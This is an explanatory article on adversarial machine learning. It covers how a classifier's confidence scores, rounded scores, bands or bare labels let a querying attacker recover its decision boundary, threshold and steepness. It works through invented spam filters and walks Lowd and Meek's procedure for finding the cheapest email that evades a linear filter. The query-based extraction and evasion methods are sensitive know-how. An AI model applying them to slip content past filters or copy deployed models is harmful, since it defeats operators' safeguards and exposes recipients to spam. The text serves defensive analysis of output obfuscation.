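# How classifier confidence scores reveal decision thresholds and boundary steepness

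## What a classifier returns and what an attacker wants to know

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a pair of photographs as the same person or different people, or a comment as acceptable or abusive. Most classifiers learn the sorting rule from labelled examples, and most compute a confidence score before returning a decision. The score measures how strongly the classifier favours a class, often as a probability between 0 and 1. The service's operator can return the full score, round it, replace it with a word such as "medium", or withhold it and return only the decision.

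The choice matters because anyone who can send inputs and read the answers can use them to study the classifier. An input and its answer together make one query. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the problem back at least to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that altered emails could defeat the simple classifiers in spam filters.

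### One email, from features to label

Take an invented spam filter that looks at two features of an email: how many links it contains, and whether the word "invoice" stands in the subject line. The filter adds these up with fixed weights:

raw score = −3 + 0.5 × (number of links) + 1.8 × (1 if "invoice" is present, otherwise 0)

An email with four links and the word "invoice" gets a score of −3 + 2 + 1.8 = 0.8. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into a probability of 0.69. Its inverse, the logit ln(p/(1 − p)), turns the probability back into 0.8. The filter then compares the probability with a decision threshold. If the operator has set it to block everything at 0.9 or above, this email gets the label "allow". A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more complicated formula, but the last steps are usually much the same.

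*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, draws a useful distinction between estimating a probability and deciding on a label. One function returns the estimated probabilities and another returns the label, which for two classes depends on whether the probability exceeds 0.5. The library's developers think that default is wrong for most uses. In their example, an insurance company does best with a threshold of about 0.02. An outsider who sees a probability and assumes that the label changes at 0.5 may therefore be far from the real threshold.

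### Boundary, threshold and steepness

People often say "finding the threshold" when they mean finding one of three different unknowns, and the toy filter is enough to distinguish them.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs, here emails, whose score equals the threshold. The threshold probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of ln 9, about 2.2. The number of links at which the filter starts to block depends on the email's other features. An email with "invoice" in the subject scores 0.86 with six links and 0.91 with seven, so it is blocked at seven. Without the word, it is blocked at eleven. In a filter with thousands of features, the boundary is a surface in thousands of dimensions.

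The decision threshold, by contrast, is a single number, 0.9, that applies to every email. The operator can change it without retraining the filter. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would block "invoice" emails with three or more links, but every email's score would stay the same.

Steepness is the rate at which the logit changes as an input moves across the boundary. Each added link raises the logit by 0.5, so the steepness in that direction is 0.5 per link. The logit is a better measure here than the probability, whose slope depends on the starting point. An extra link raises the logit by 0.5 whether the probability starts at 0.5 or 0.9, but it raises the probability by about 12 percentage points in the first case and only about 4 in the second.

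These are separate unknowns. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the operator doubles all the weights, including the constant. The filter still blocks the same emails, because doubling the weighted sum does not change its sign. But the steepness doubles, and the four-link email now scores 0.83 instead of 0.69. Someone who sees only labels cannot tell these two filters apart. They also cannot tell the original filter, with its constant of −3 and threshold of 0.9, from one with a constant of −5.2 and a threshold of 0.5. Labels can help locate the boundary, but they don't show which score triggers the decision or how steeply the score rises.

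Conversely, someone who sees a score of 0.69 and never learns what happened to the email can work out the steepness, but not the threshold. With both scores and decisions, they can recover all three using a few queries and some algebra.

### Who needs which

A spammer who wants one message delivered is attempting evasion, which means changing an input until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. The spammer only needs to know the boundary near that message. Scores make the search much easier because they change before the decision does. For example, an email with twelve links and the word "invoice" might score 0.992. Removing one link lowers the score to 0.987, while removing the word instead lowers it to 0.953. The filter blocks all three versions, so labels alone wouldn't tell the sender which change helped more, but the scores show that the word contributes more than three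 links do. A sender who also knew the threshold would know how much further the score had to fall.

Model extraction is more demanding, because the attacker wants a copy that gives the same or nearly the same answers as the target, and so needs to know the whole decision boundary. *Extract AI Model*, an entry in the public D3FEND catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, describes the usual procedure, which is to query the model many times and use its answers as labels to train a separate model. One motive is to stop paying per query. If the copy has to return the same probabilities as well as the same decisions, the attacker must also match the boundary's steepness. Vassilev and colleagues add that extraction is often a means to another end, because an attacker with a good copy can practise evasion on it with full view of its workings.

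Honest users also want scores, partly so they can choose an operating point, the threshold that best balances missed cases against false alarms. scikit-learn gives the example of physicians looking for tumours. A missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test, so they would want to flag patients at a probability much lower than 0.5. Users can't make that adjustment if the classifier returns only labels, based on a threshold someone else has fixed.

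Another reason to return a score is to decide which cases a person should review. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that passes the inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The steepness of the boundary affects how many cases are marked uncertain. If an analyst reviews everything that scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the toy filter's review zone is about 1.6 links wide. Doubling the weights shrinks it to about 0.8 links.

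Legitimate users and attackers can use the same confidence scores, but legitimate uses don't always require showing them to the person who submits the input. A hospital can tune its threshold on its own records, and an analyst can read scores on an internal screen, while the person who submits the input sees only the outcome.

### How much one answer can carry

The common output formats form a scale from rich to poor. For the four-link email they look like this, with bands that the example sets at below 0.4, 0.4 to 0.8, and above 0.8:

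| Output | Answer | Possible values | Most bits per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-precision probability (64-bit number) | 0.6899744811276125 | about 4.6 × 10^18 | about 62 |
| Probability rounded to two decimals | 0.69 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Probability rounded to one decimal | 0.7 | 11 | 3.5 |
| One of three bands | medium | 3 | 1.6 |
| Label | allow | 2 | 1 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An output with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits. A confidence score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits.

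Each answer carries a limited amount of information, so an attacker needs a minimum number of queries. Finding which of 1,000 equally likely positions an unknown occupies takes about 10 bits, which requires at least ten yes-or-no answers or at least two scores reported to two decimals. Choosing inputs more cleverly can't lower this minimum as long as the answers are the only source of information.

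Real answers usually carry less information than the ceiling, which assumes that every possible value is equally likely. A filter that allows 99% of the emails it receives delivers an average of only 0.08 bits per label, because the label is nearly always "allow". An attacker can learn more per query by choosing inputs for which both labels are about equally likely. Bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes, works for this reason. Scores also carry less information when some values are much more common than others. Suppose a classifier reports scores to two decimals but returns 0.00 on 45% of inputs and 1.00 on another 45%, with the rest spread evenly over the other 99 values. Its average score carries about 2 bits, compared with a maximum of 6.7.

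Printed digits can also make a score look more informative than it is. The classifier in scikit-learn's example is a decision tree that applies at most two tests to each input, so it has at most four end points and can return at most four different probabilities. A score such as 0.9583 therefore carries at most 2 bits of information, which may not concern what the attacker wants to know.

The scale also assumes two classes. An image classifier that picks one of 1,000 object names returns up to 10 bits in a bare label, which is more than a two-decimal score gives for a yes-or-no question. A list of probabilities for all 1,000 names carries far more. The output format therefore includes the number of classes and the length of the list, as well as the number of decimals.

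### Who can ask and who sees the answer

All of this concerns people who can both submit inputs and read the results. A developer who pays for a cloud service can do both. An email sender can submit as many messages as the filter will accept, but the score goes to the recipient's mail system, and the sender learns at most whether the message arrived. A loan applicant may receive a detailed personal score but can hardly apply 500 times with slightly different incomes, though applicants could pool their results.

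This is why a score leaks less when only the operator sees it than when the person it judges can see it too. That person still observes the outcome, such as a blocked post or a locked account, which is close to a label. For a two-way decision, the outcome reveals at most 1 bit per attempt, and it is often slow and ambiguous.

Operators sometimes expose class scores unintentionally. MITRE D3FEND's *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers scores that the system does not need to function and that nobody intended for end users, but that appear in logs or API responses. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's entries on AI, includes a 2019 exercise in which researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to get past the real one.

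### The standard names, and the standard advice

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The relevant capability here is query access, their term for being able to submit inputs and receive "labels or model confidences". An attacker with query access and no other knowledge of the model mounts a black-box attack, and one with full knowledge mounts a white-box attack. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when an attacker knows that a filter uses a logistic formula but doesn't know its weights. Knowing the formula lets the attacker learn a lot from a few scores.

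MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020, last updated July 2026) lists the techniques attackers use at each stage of an operation. It distinguishes direct access to a model through its API from indirect access through a product that contains one.

| Term | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access by queries | Query access | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040); AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) |
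| Evasion | Evasion (NISTAML.022); Black-box Evasion (NISTAML.025) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Model extraction | Model Extraction (NISTAML.031) | Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) |

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish score-based black-box evasion attacks, in which the attacker obtains confidence scores or logits, from decision-based ones, in which the attacker obtains only the predicted label. Which attacks are available therefore depends on what the classifier returns.

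The advice to return less detail comes mainly from MITRE, which calls it Passive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002). According to the entry as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, giving end users less faithful outputs can make it harder for an attacker to extract information about the model and optimise attacks against it. Suggested measures include lower numerical precision, fewer results and less specific classes. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a foundation for software security, lists "obscure confidence" among its controls because many attacks rely on rich output. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, has drafted a similar requirement to omit the confidence or round it "so it cannot be used for optimization".

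That last phrase is an overstatement. Rounding to two decimals leaves up to 6.7 bits in each answer, and decision-based attacks need no confidence score. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues suggest defending against model extraction by limiting the number of queries, detecting suspicious ones and building systems that leak less through side channels such as power consumption. They do not mention coarser outputs among these defenses, and they warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around the ones they list.

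## One input varied along a line, worked with numbers

It is easiest to count what a coarser answer conceals when one input changes and everything else stays fixed. Take a second invented filter, which looks at a single number t between 0 and 100, perhaps the percentage of an email's phrases that also occur in known spam. Its confidence score is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where m is the midpoint, the value of t at which the score is 0.5, and k is the steepness. This filter has k = 0.2 and m = 60, and it blocks an email when p is at least 0.8. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, about 1.386, so the decision boundary lies at t = 60 + 1.386/0.2 = 66.93.

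The attacker can submit any value of t and knows that the score follows a logistic curve, but doesn't know k, m or the threshold.

### Two exact scores give the curve

Taking logits turns the curve into a straight line, logit = k(t − m), and two points determine a straight line. Suppose the attacker queries t = 50 and t = 65 and gets back 0.119203 and 0.731059. The logits of these scores are −2 and 1, so:

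k(50 − m) = −2

k(65 − m) = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 15k = 3, so k = 0.2, and either equation then gives m = 60. The attacker can now compute the score at every t without another query. Any other two values of t would have worked, provided the service returned enough digits. One more query can test the assumption that the curve is logistic. The fitted curve predicts a score of 0.982014 at t = 80, and a different score would mean that the formula is wrong.

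*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) gives the general version. A logistic classifier with d features has d weights and one constant, and each exact score supplies one linear equation in those d + 1 unknowns. So d + 1 queries are necessary, and they are sufficient if none of the equations follows from the others. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch.

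### The threshold takes a few decisions

As with the first filter, the attacker cannot find the threshold from the scores alone and also has to see what the filter does with the email.

Knowing the curve makes this quick, because the attacker can choose a t that produces any score they like, using t = m + logit(score)/k. They can therefore run the bisection on the score itself, starting from the full range of 0 to 1:

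| Query | Score aimed at | t submitted | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60.00 | allow |
| 2 | 0.75 | 65.49 | allow |
| 3 | 0.875 | 69.73 | block |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 67.33 | block |
| 5 | 0.7813 | 66.36 | allow |
| 6 | 0.7969 | 66.83 | allow |
| 7 | 0.8047 | 67.08 | block |

After seven queries, the threshold must lie between 0.797 and 0.805. An attacker who suspects that operators prefer round numbers will guess 0.8. If the first two answers, at t = 50 and t = 65, had included decisions as well as scores, the attacker would already have known that the threshold was above 0.731. Five more queries would then have been enough to find it, so seven in total would have recovered all three unknowns.

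### Labels give the boundary and nothing else

Now suppose the filter returns only "allow" or "block", and the attacker already knows that it allows t = 0 and blocks t = 100. The attacker tries 50 (allow), then 75 (block), 62.5 (allow), 68.75 (block) and so on, halving the interval each time. After n queries the interval is 100/2^n wide, so getting it below 0.01 takes 14 queries.

Bisection has some advantages over more sophisticated methods. *Survey of Methods for Solving Systems of Nonlinear Equations, Part I* (2022) points out that it needs only the sign of a function, that the desired accuracy determines the number of steps in advance, and that no method converges faster in the worst case. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Random Bisection Method* (2026), cutting the interval at its midpoint shrinks it at least as fast on average as the randomised versions do.

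But the 14 labels locate only the boundary, at 66.93. A steeper filter with k = 2, m = 66.2383 and the same threshold of 0.8 has its boundary at 66.2383 + 1.386/2, which is also 66.93. An email with t = 65 scores 0.73 in the original filter and 0.08 in the steeper one, and both allow it. At t = 70 the scores are 0.88 and 0.999, and both filters block the email. The labels agree at every value of t, so no number of labels can distinguish the two filters.

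Even an attacker who knew the threshold was 0.8 could not determine k and m, because the boundary's position gives only one equation, m + 1.386/k = 66.93, and infinitely many pairs of k and m satisfy it.

### The same ambiguity with many features

With d features, the logit is w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, or w·x + b, and the filter blocks when w·x + b − θ ≥ 0, where θ is the logit of the decision threshold. Multiplying every weight and the constant b − θ by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, as doubling the weights did in the first filter. Labels can therefore determine the weight vector w only up to a positive scale. That scale is the steepness, because the logit rises by the length of w for each unit of movement straight across the boundary.

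The filter has d weights, a constant and a threshold, for a total of d + 2 unknowns. Labels alone can determine at most d of them, exact scores can determine d + 1, and scores together with decisions can determine all d + 2. Labels also require more queries. In d dimensions, d points in general position determine a flat boundary, so if finding each point takes 14 queries, a filter with 20 features takes about 280 label-only queries, compared with 21 exact scores.

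Labels do reveal how the features trade off against each other, because a common scale cancels out of the ratio of two weights. In the email filter that counted links, the word "invoice" had the same effect as 1.8/0.5 = 3.6 links. The label changes at seven links with the word and eleven without it. Because links come in whole numbers, this shows only that the word is equivalent to between three and five links. With a feature that varied continuously, the attacker could measure the ratio as precisely as they wanted.

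Economists have the same problem when they observe what people choose but not how strongly they prefer it. *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models* (2013) proves that the data cannot fix the scale of a hidden quantity, because the quantity is at least zero exactly when any positive multiple of it is. Charles Manski's 1975 model of choices such as whether to join a programme has this limit. Researchers using it can hope to learn the parameters only up to scale, according to *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026). Applied economists often report ratios of coefficients for this reason, as *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) explains.

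### Small changes and the slope they reveal

A spammer with one email to deliver wants to know which change lowers the email's spam score fastest. The standard tool is a finite difference, calculated by changing one feature by a small step h and dividing the change in score by h.

At t = 65, the true slope of p is k × p × (1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.0393 per unit of t. A one-sided estimate uses the scores at 65 and 66, which are 0.7311 and 0.7685. Their difference gives a slope of 0.0375, about 5% too low because the curve bends between the two points. A two-sided estimate takes the difference between the scores at 64 and 66 and divides it by 2, which gives 0.0393, correct to about 0.1%. With d features, the one-sided method takes d + 1 queries and the two-sided method takes 2d. Together, the slopes for all the features approximate the gradient, which points in the direction that increases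 the score fastest.

This procedure works on any smooth score, logistic or not. If the classifier returns only labels, the procedure gives zero unless the two queries lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

Smoothness also helps the attacker find the boundary. Suppose the score follows a different S-shaped curve, the cumulative normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 8. The attacker wrongly believes the curve is logistic but knows that the filter blocks at 0.8. Queries at 50 and 65 return 0.1056 and 0.7340. Drawing a straight line through their logits and extending it to 1.386, the logit of 0.8, puts the boundary at 66.767, only 0.034 above the true value of 66.733. The attacker then queries 66.767, gets 0.8012, and draws a new line through the two latest points. The new estimate is 66.732, within 0.001 of the true value after three queries. Label-only bisection would take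 17 queries to narrow the range to 0.001.

Numerical analysts call this the secant method. Near a simple crossing, each new error is roughly proportional to the previous one raised to the power 1.618, according to *Secant Line Search for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2025), so the number of correct digits grows by about 60% at each step. Bisection adds one binary digit per query, however close it already is. Newton's method, which uses the exact slope at each point, raises the exponent to 2, but an attacker who sees only scores would need extra queries to estimate that slope.

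The speed depends on starting near the solution. *On Convergence of the Secant Method* (2025) assumes starting values sufficiently close to it, and a line through two points on a nearly flat part of the curve can send the next query far outside the range. An attacker can guard against this by keeping a bracket, with one point that the filter allows and one that it blocks, and using bisection whenever the line points outside it. In the worst case, this saves few queries compared with using labels alone, but smooth scores rarely produce the worst case, so the extra digits usually save queries.

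### Rounding to two decimals

If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, each answer can be wrong by up to 0.005. What matters to the attacker is the resulting error in the logit, which is about 0.005/(p(1 − p)). It is smallest in the middle of the curve and grows towards both ends:

| t | True logit | Exact score | Rounded score | Logits consistent with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
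| 50 | −2 | 0.1192 | 0.12 | −2.04 to −1.95 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 65 | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.73 | 0.97 to 1.02 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.9820 | 0.98 | 3.66 to 4.18 |
| 90 | 6 | 0.9975 | 1.00 | above 5.29 |

Rounding to two decimals has little effect on the estimates from the original two queries. From 0.12 and 0.73, the attacker calculates k = 0.199 and m = 60.0, and with a threshold of 0.8 would put the boundary at 66.97 instead of 66.93. The error is small partly by luck, because both exact scores are only about 0.001 from their rounded values and could have been as far as 0.005 away. But even with the largest possible rounding errors, k must lie between 0.194 and 0.204. In the experiments on trained models described later, rounding to two decimals also leaves most of the leak in place.

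Rounding loses more information far from the midpoint. The filter returns any score of 0.995 or more as 1.00 and any score below 0.005 as 0.00. These limits are logits of about 5.3 and −5.3, so the returned score is constant below t = 33.5 and above t = 86.5, which together make up nearly half the range. Queries at t = 20 and t = 30 both return 0.00, so the attacker learns only that the midpoint is at a higher t.

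Rounding also hides the effect of small steps. An attacker who starts at t = 65 and tries 64.9 and 65.1 gets 0.73 both times and might conclude that t makes no difference. Trying 63 and 67 instead gives 0.65 and 0.80, for an estimated slope of 0.0375, within 5% of the true one. Near t = 80 the steps have to be larger still, because the filter returns 0.98 everywhere from 78.3 to 80.9.

The best step is large enough to keep rounding error from dominating the result but small enough not to average over the bend in the curve. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021) gives the step h for two-sided differences of noisy measurements as the cube root of 3σ/M, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and M is a limit on the function's third derivative. Rounding to two decimals behaves roughly like noise with σ = 0.0029.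 The third derivative of this logistic curve never exceeds k³/8 = 0.001, so the recommended step is about 2. For the steep filter, with k = 2, it is about 0.2.

An attacker who doesn't know k can't calculate M in advance. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a method that instead adjusts the step until the error from the bend balances the error from the noise. In practice this takes a few extra queries, and the attacker increases the step if the answers don't change.

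### Steep boundaries are hard to see from far away

The steep filter with k = 2 and m = 66.24 shows how much the attacker's position matters. Its two-decimal scores vary only between t = 63.6 and t = 68.9, a range of about 5 units out of 100, compared with 53 for the original filter. The two queries that solved the first problem now return 0.00 and 0.08, and only the second score is useful for working out the curve.

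Unrounded scores help more near 0 than near 1, because 64-bit numbers are much coarser near 1. At t = 50 the true score is about 8 × 10^−15, which a computer can store accurately, so the unrounded score would still give the right logit. But once the logit passes about 37, the computed score is exactly 1. In the steep filter this happens above about t = 85. An operator could remove this limit by returning the logits directly.

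Rounding hides the steepness only while the attacker's queries are far from the threshold. The attacker can still use the rounded scores as labels, trying a higher input after 0.00 and a lower one after 1.00. Bisection queries 50 (0.00), 75 (1.00), 62.5 (0.00), 68.75 (0.99) and 65.625 (0.23), so by the fifth query the attacker is on the slope and can start solving equations. Doubling the steepness halves the width of the slope, which adds about one bisection step. A classifier that seems to return only 0.00 and 1.00 therefore protects its steepness against someone who samples inputs at random, but much less against someone who searches for the threshold.

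### Three bands are enough

Suppose the operator goes further and returns only "low", "medium" or "high", with known edges at 0.3 and 0.7. The logits of the edges are −0.847 and 0.847. The attacker bisects twice, once for the change from low to medium and once for the change from medium to high, and finds them at t = 55.76 and t = 64.24. That gives two equations of the same form as before:

k(55.76 − m) = −0.847

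k(64.24 − m) = 0.847

The solution is k = 0.2 and m = 60. Each bisection takes 14 queries to get within 0.01, but the two searches share their first three queries (50, 75 and 62.5), so 25 are enough in total. Taking the middle of each final interval leaves an error of less than 0.1% in k. An attacker who accepts an error of about 10% needs 11 queries.

With bands, the attacker can use the same method as with exact scores, but needs extra queries to recover the missing digits. Each edge whose score the attacker knows gives a point where they know the logit exactly. Two such points give two equations, which determine the line. A label-only service doesn't provide the second equation. If the operator kept the edges secret, the attacker would still find the two values of t but could not turn the distance between them into a steepness. This offers little protection if the edges appear in the documentation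 or people can guess them.

Rounded scores are also bands, but narrower. A score rounded to two decimals changes from 0.73 to 0.74 when the true score passes 0.735. An attacker can bisect to find the input where this happens, and then knows the logit at that input to as many digits as they want. The errors in the table above therefore apply only to a single answer, and an attacker can reduce them with more queries. The same idea applies to face matchers that report their scores in steps.

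Knudson, Saab and Ward (2014) proved a version of this result for one-bit sensors in *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation*. Such a sensor records only whether a weighted sum of an unknown signal's components is positive or negative, so its readings contain no information about the signal's size. They show that adding known shifts to the sums before taking the sign makes the size recoverable. One of their methods uses the same shift throughout and counts what fraction of the readings are negative.

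Knudson and colleagues need only one known shift because their signal has no unknown constant. The filter has an unknown constant, its midpoint m, so the attacker needs two edges. This is also why knowing that a label changes at 0.8 did not help. If the attacker knew m from some other source, one edge would be enough.

### Labels drawn at random

So far the filter has given the same email the same label every time. Suppose instead that it blocks at random, with probability p(t). Each answer is still a single bit, but the answers now reveal the steepness, because the attacker can submit the same t repeatedly and count how often the filter blocks it. The fraction of blocks approaches p(t), the score that the operator meant to hide.

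The fraction approaches p slowly, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) after n repeats. At p = 0.7, reducing that error to 0.01 takes 0.21/0.0001 = 2,100 repeats, while a two-decimal score gives the same precision in a single answer. Doing the same at p = 0.3 takes another 2,100 repeats, and the two fractions together give k with a standard error of about 4%.

The attacker can do better by choosing which values of t to query. Statisticians have worked out the best doses to test in dose-response experiments, where each animal or insect either dies or survives and the chance of death follows a logistic curve. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) shows that the joint uncertainty about the curve's position and steepness is smallest when the trials are split evenly between two doses, where the probabilities of death are 0.176 and 0.824. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes these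 as the two shoulders of the curve, where a small change in dose still changes the response. For the filter, they lie at t = 52.3 and t = 67.7. About 290 answers, split evenly between them, would give k with a standard error of 10% and m with a standard error of about 0.8. The attacker needs a rough estimate of the curve to find these points, so some of the queries must go toward that first.

If the attacker only wants to know where the filter starts blocking more often than not, the problem is noisy binary search. Answers close to the midpoint are much less reliable than answers far away, so the classic version doesn't fit here. That version, which Burnashev and Zigangirov posed in 1974, assumes that every answer is wrong with the same probability. Karp and Kleinberg dealt with the harder case in 2007. They asked how many flips it takes, in a row of coins sorted by their unknown chance of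 landing heads, to find where that chance crosses a target, to within a tolerance ε.

Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, determined the constant in the number of flips needed. For n coins, a target probability τ and a tolerance ε, the main term is 2τ(1 − τ)/ε² × ln n. With 100 settings of t, a target of one half and a tolerance of 0.05, that comes to about 920 answers, which give the attacker an estimate roughly between t = 59 and t = 61. With fixed labels, seven queries narrow the range to less than one unit. Ordinary bisection with each question repeated many times takes longer than Gretta and Price's method. In their experiments with a billion coins and a tolerance of 0.1, it used 2.3 times as many flips, and both of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms did worse than that.

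The 920 is much larger than the 290 answers that gave both k and m, but the two numbers rest on different assumptions. Gretta and Price assume only that the probability never falls as t rises. The 290 is enough only if the curve is exactly logistic and the attacker already knows where to sample it. Knowing the formula saves queries even when the answers are random.

Psychologists have worked on the same estimation problem for decades. They show someone a faint light or play a quiet tone, ask whether the person noticed it, and fit a curve to the yes and no answers. They define the threshold as the intensity at which people answer correctly with some chosen probability, often 75%. In the filter, this corresponds to a value of t, not to the decision threshold of 0.8. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, reviewed methods that choose each stimulus based on earlier answers,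 and already found a "bewildering variety" of them. The early methods estimated only the threshold. Later ones, described in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, estimate the threshold and the slope together, some by choosing the stimulus expected to yield the most information about both.

Their experience suggests that steepness is harder to estimate than the threshold. According to *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, researchers often fix the slope in advance because estimating it as well takes many more trials, even though a wrong value can bias the threshold. Estimating the threshold alone can take fairly few trials. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated observers who answered between 60 and 120 questions. With 120 questions, the two best methods had a typical bias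 below 0.5%, and the middle half of their estimates spanned about 15%.

They also tested observers whose performance rises with the stimulus and then falls again. Methods that assumed a steadily rising curve failed, with median biases above 4,000%, and more trials didn't fix this. An attacker who bisects along a line in a complicated classifier makes the same assumption. If the score rises past the threshold and later drops below it, bisection will find at most one of the crossings and won't reveal the other.

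The operator can also make the decision random by adding noise to the logit before comparing it with the threshold. The noise turns a hard step into a gradual curve, which again makes the size of the hidden quantity measurable. Signal engineers call such deliberate noise dither. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) notes that it can help with reconstruction, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (2026) points out that the engineer who designs the dither knows its every value. An attacker doesn't know these values and has to work from the decision frequencies alone. *Binary Iterative Hard Thresholding Converges with Optimal Number of Measurements* (2022) observes that some control over the noise, or just an assumption about its distribution, is enough to estimate the size.

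Without such an assumption, the attacker learns the steepness only relative to the noise. A filter with k = 0.2 and a little noise produces the same block frequencies as one with k = 2, ten times the noise and a midpoint shifted to match. Economists handle this by setting the spread of the noise to a standard value and measuring everything else against it. This is enough to predict how often the filter will block, but to reproduce the hidden score, the attacker would have to know how much noise the operator had added.

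## Two spam filters, one answering yes or no and one exposing its scores

Researchers have attacked spam filters with and without access to their scores. In the first case below, the researchers trained their own filters, which answered only "spam" or "not spam". In the second, a commercial product attached scores to the emails it processed, and some of those scores got back to the senders.

### The cheapest message that gets through

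Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, started from the spammer's problem. The filter blocks the spammer's ideal email, the one with the best sales pitch. Changes make the email less effective, some more than others. Removing the product's name, for instance, probably does more harm than removing most other words. The spammer wants the version that loses the least effectiveness while still getting past the filter. Lowd and Meek called the task of learning enough about a filter to find that version adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

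They usually write the cost of an email x as a weighted sum of its differences from the ideal email xᵃ:

cost(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other email and see its label. A family of filters is ACRE learnable if some method always finds the lowest-cost accepted email with a polynomial number of queries. That number grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting emails. When finding the exact minimum isn't feasible, Lowd and Meek look instead for an accepted email whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

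Some filters are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a filter accepts only two of all possible emails, and the attacker starts with the one they like less. Every new query returns "blocked" until the attacker finds the preferred email, so the only method is to try every possible email. Linear filters are much easier to learn, because each change of label reveals something about the whole boundary.

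### Line searches, one feature at a time

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features is easiest to follow on a small invented filter. The filter uses three percentages: t, the share of an email's phrases that occur in known spam; c, the share of its letters that are capitals; and r, the share of its words that are common in ordinary business mail. It blocks an email when 0.2t + 0.1c − 0.05r exceeds 12.

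The attacker's ideal email has t = 60, c = 70 and r = 20. Its weighted sum is 18, above the cutoff of 12, so the filter blocks it. A harmless email with t = 20, c = 5 and r = 60 gets through. The attacker knows the features but not the weights or the cutoff.

1. The attacker turns the blocked email into the accepted one by changing one feature at a time. Lowering t from 60 to 20 brings the sum down to 10, so the label changes at the first step, and t must have a non-zero weight. In general this stage takes at most one query per feature.
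2. Leaving c and r alone, the attacker uses bisection on t and finds the boundary at t = 30.
3. The attacker assigns t a weight of 1, since labels determine the weights only up to scale anyway, and moves to t = 29. The filter accepts this email, which lies one unit of t below the boundary.
4. From there, the attacker raises c until the label changes, at c = 72. Two points of c do the work of one point of t, so the weight of c is 0.5. Lowering r by four points, to 16, also changes the label, so the weight of r is −0.25.

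The true weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05 are in the same proportions. In the fourth step, the attacker doesn't know how far to go, so each line search increases the change exponentially until the label flips and then bisects. Changing a feature with zero weight would never flip the label, so the method limits the size of the change and treats the weight as zero if the label hasn't flipped by then.

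Because the filter's sum and the attacker's cost are both linear, the attacker can then evade the filter at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If a point of t costs 3 and a point of c or r costs 1, the ratios are 0.33 for t, 0.5 for c and 0.25 for r, so the attacker should reduce the capitals. With one more line search from the ideal email, the attacker finds that c has to fall to 10, at a cost of 60. Lowering t to 30 instead would have cost 90.

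Each line search stops slightly short of the exact answer, so the result's cost may be slightly above the minimum. Lowd and Meek prove that this cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above zero that the attacker chooses. The number of queries per feature grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so tightening the tolerance from 10% to 1% adds only three or four queries to each search.

The proof assumes that the attacker can move any feature as far as necessary, but real features often have limits. In the invented filter, an attacker who changed only r would have to raise it from 20% to 140% to evade detection.

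### When a word is either there or not

Many spam filters use Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present. The attacker can't move such a feature gradually towards the boundary, so the weights are much harder to learn.

Lowd and Meek show that it can be hard even to find out whether a word affects the label at all. Suppose the other words have whole-number weights, the cutoff is a whole number, and the word in question has a weight between 0 and 1. Adding that word can change the label only in an email whose other words' weights add up to exactly the cutoff. Even if all the weights are known, finding such an email requires choosing words whose weights sum to the cutoff. This is the subset sum problem, which has no known fast general method.

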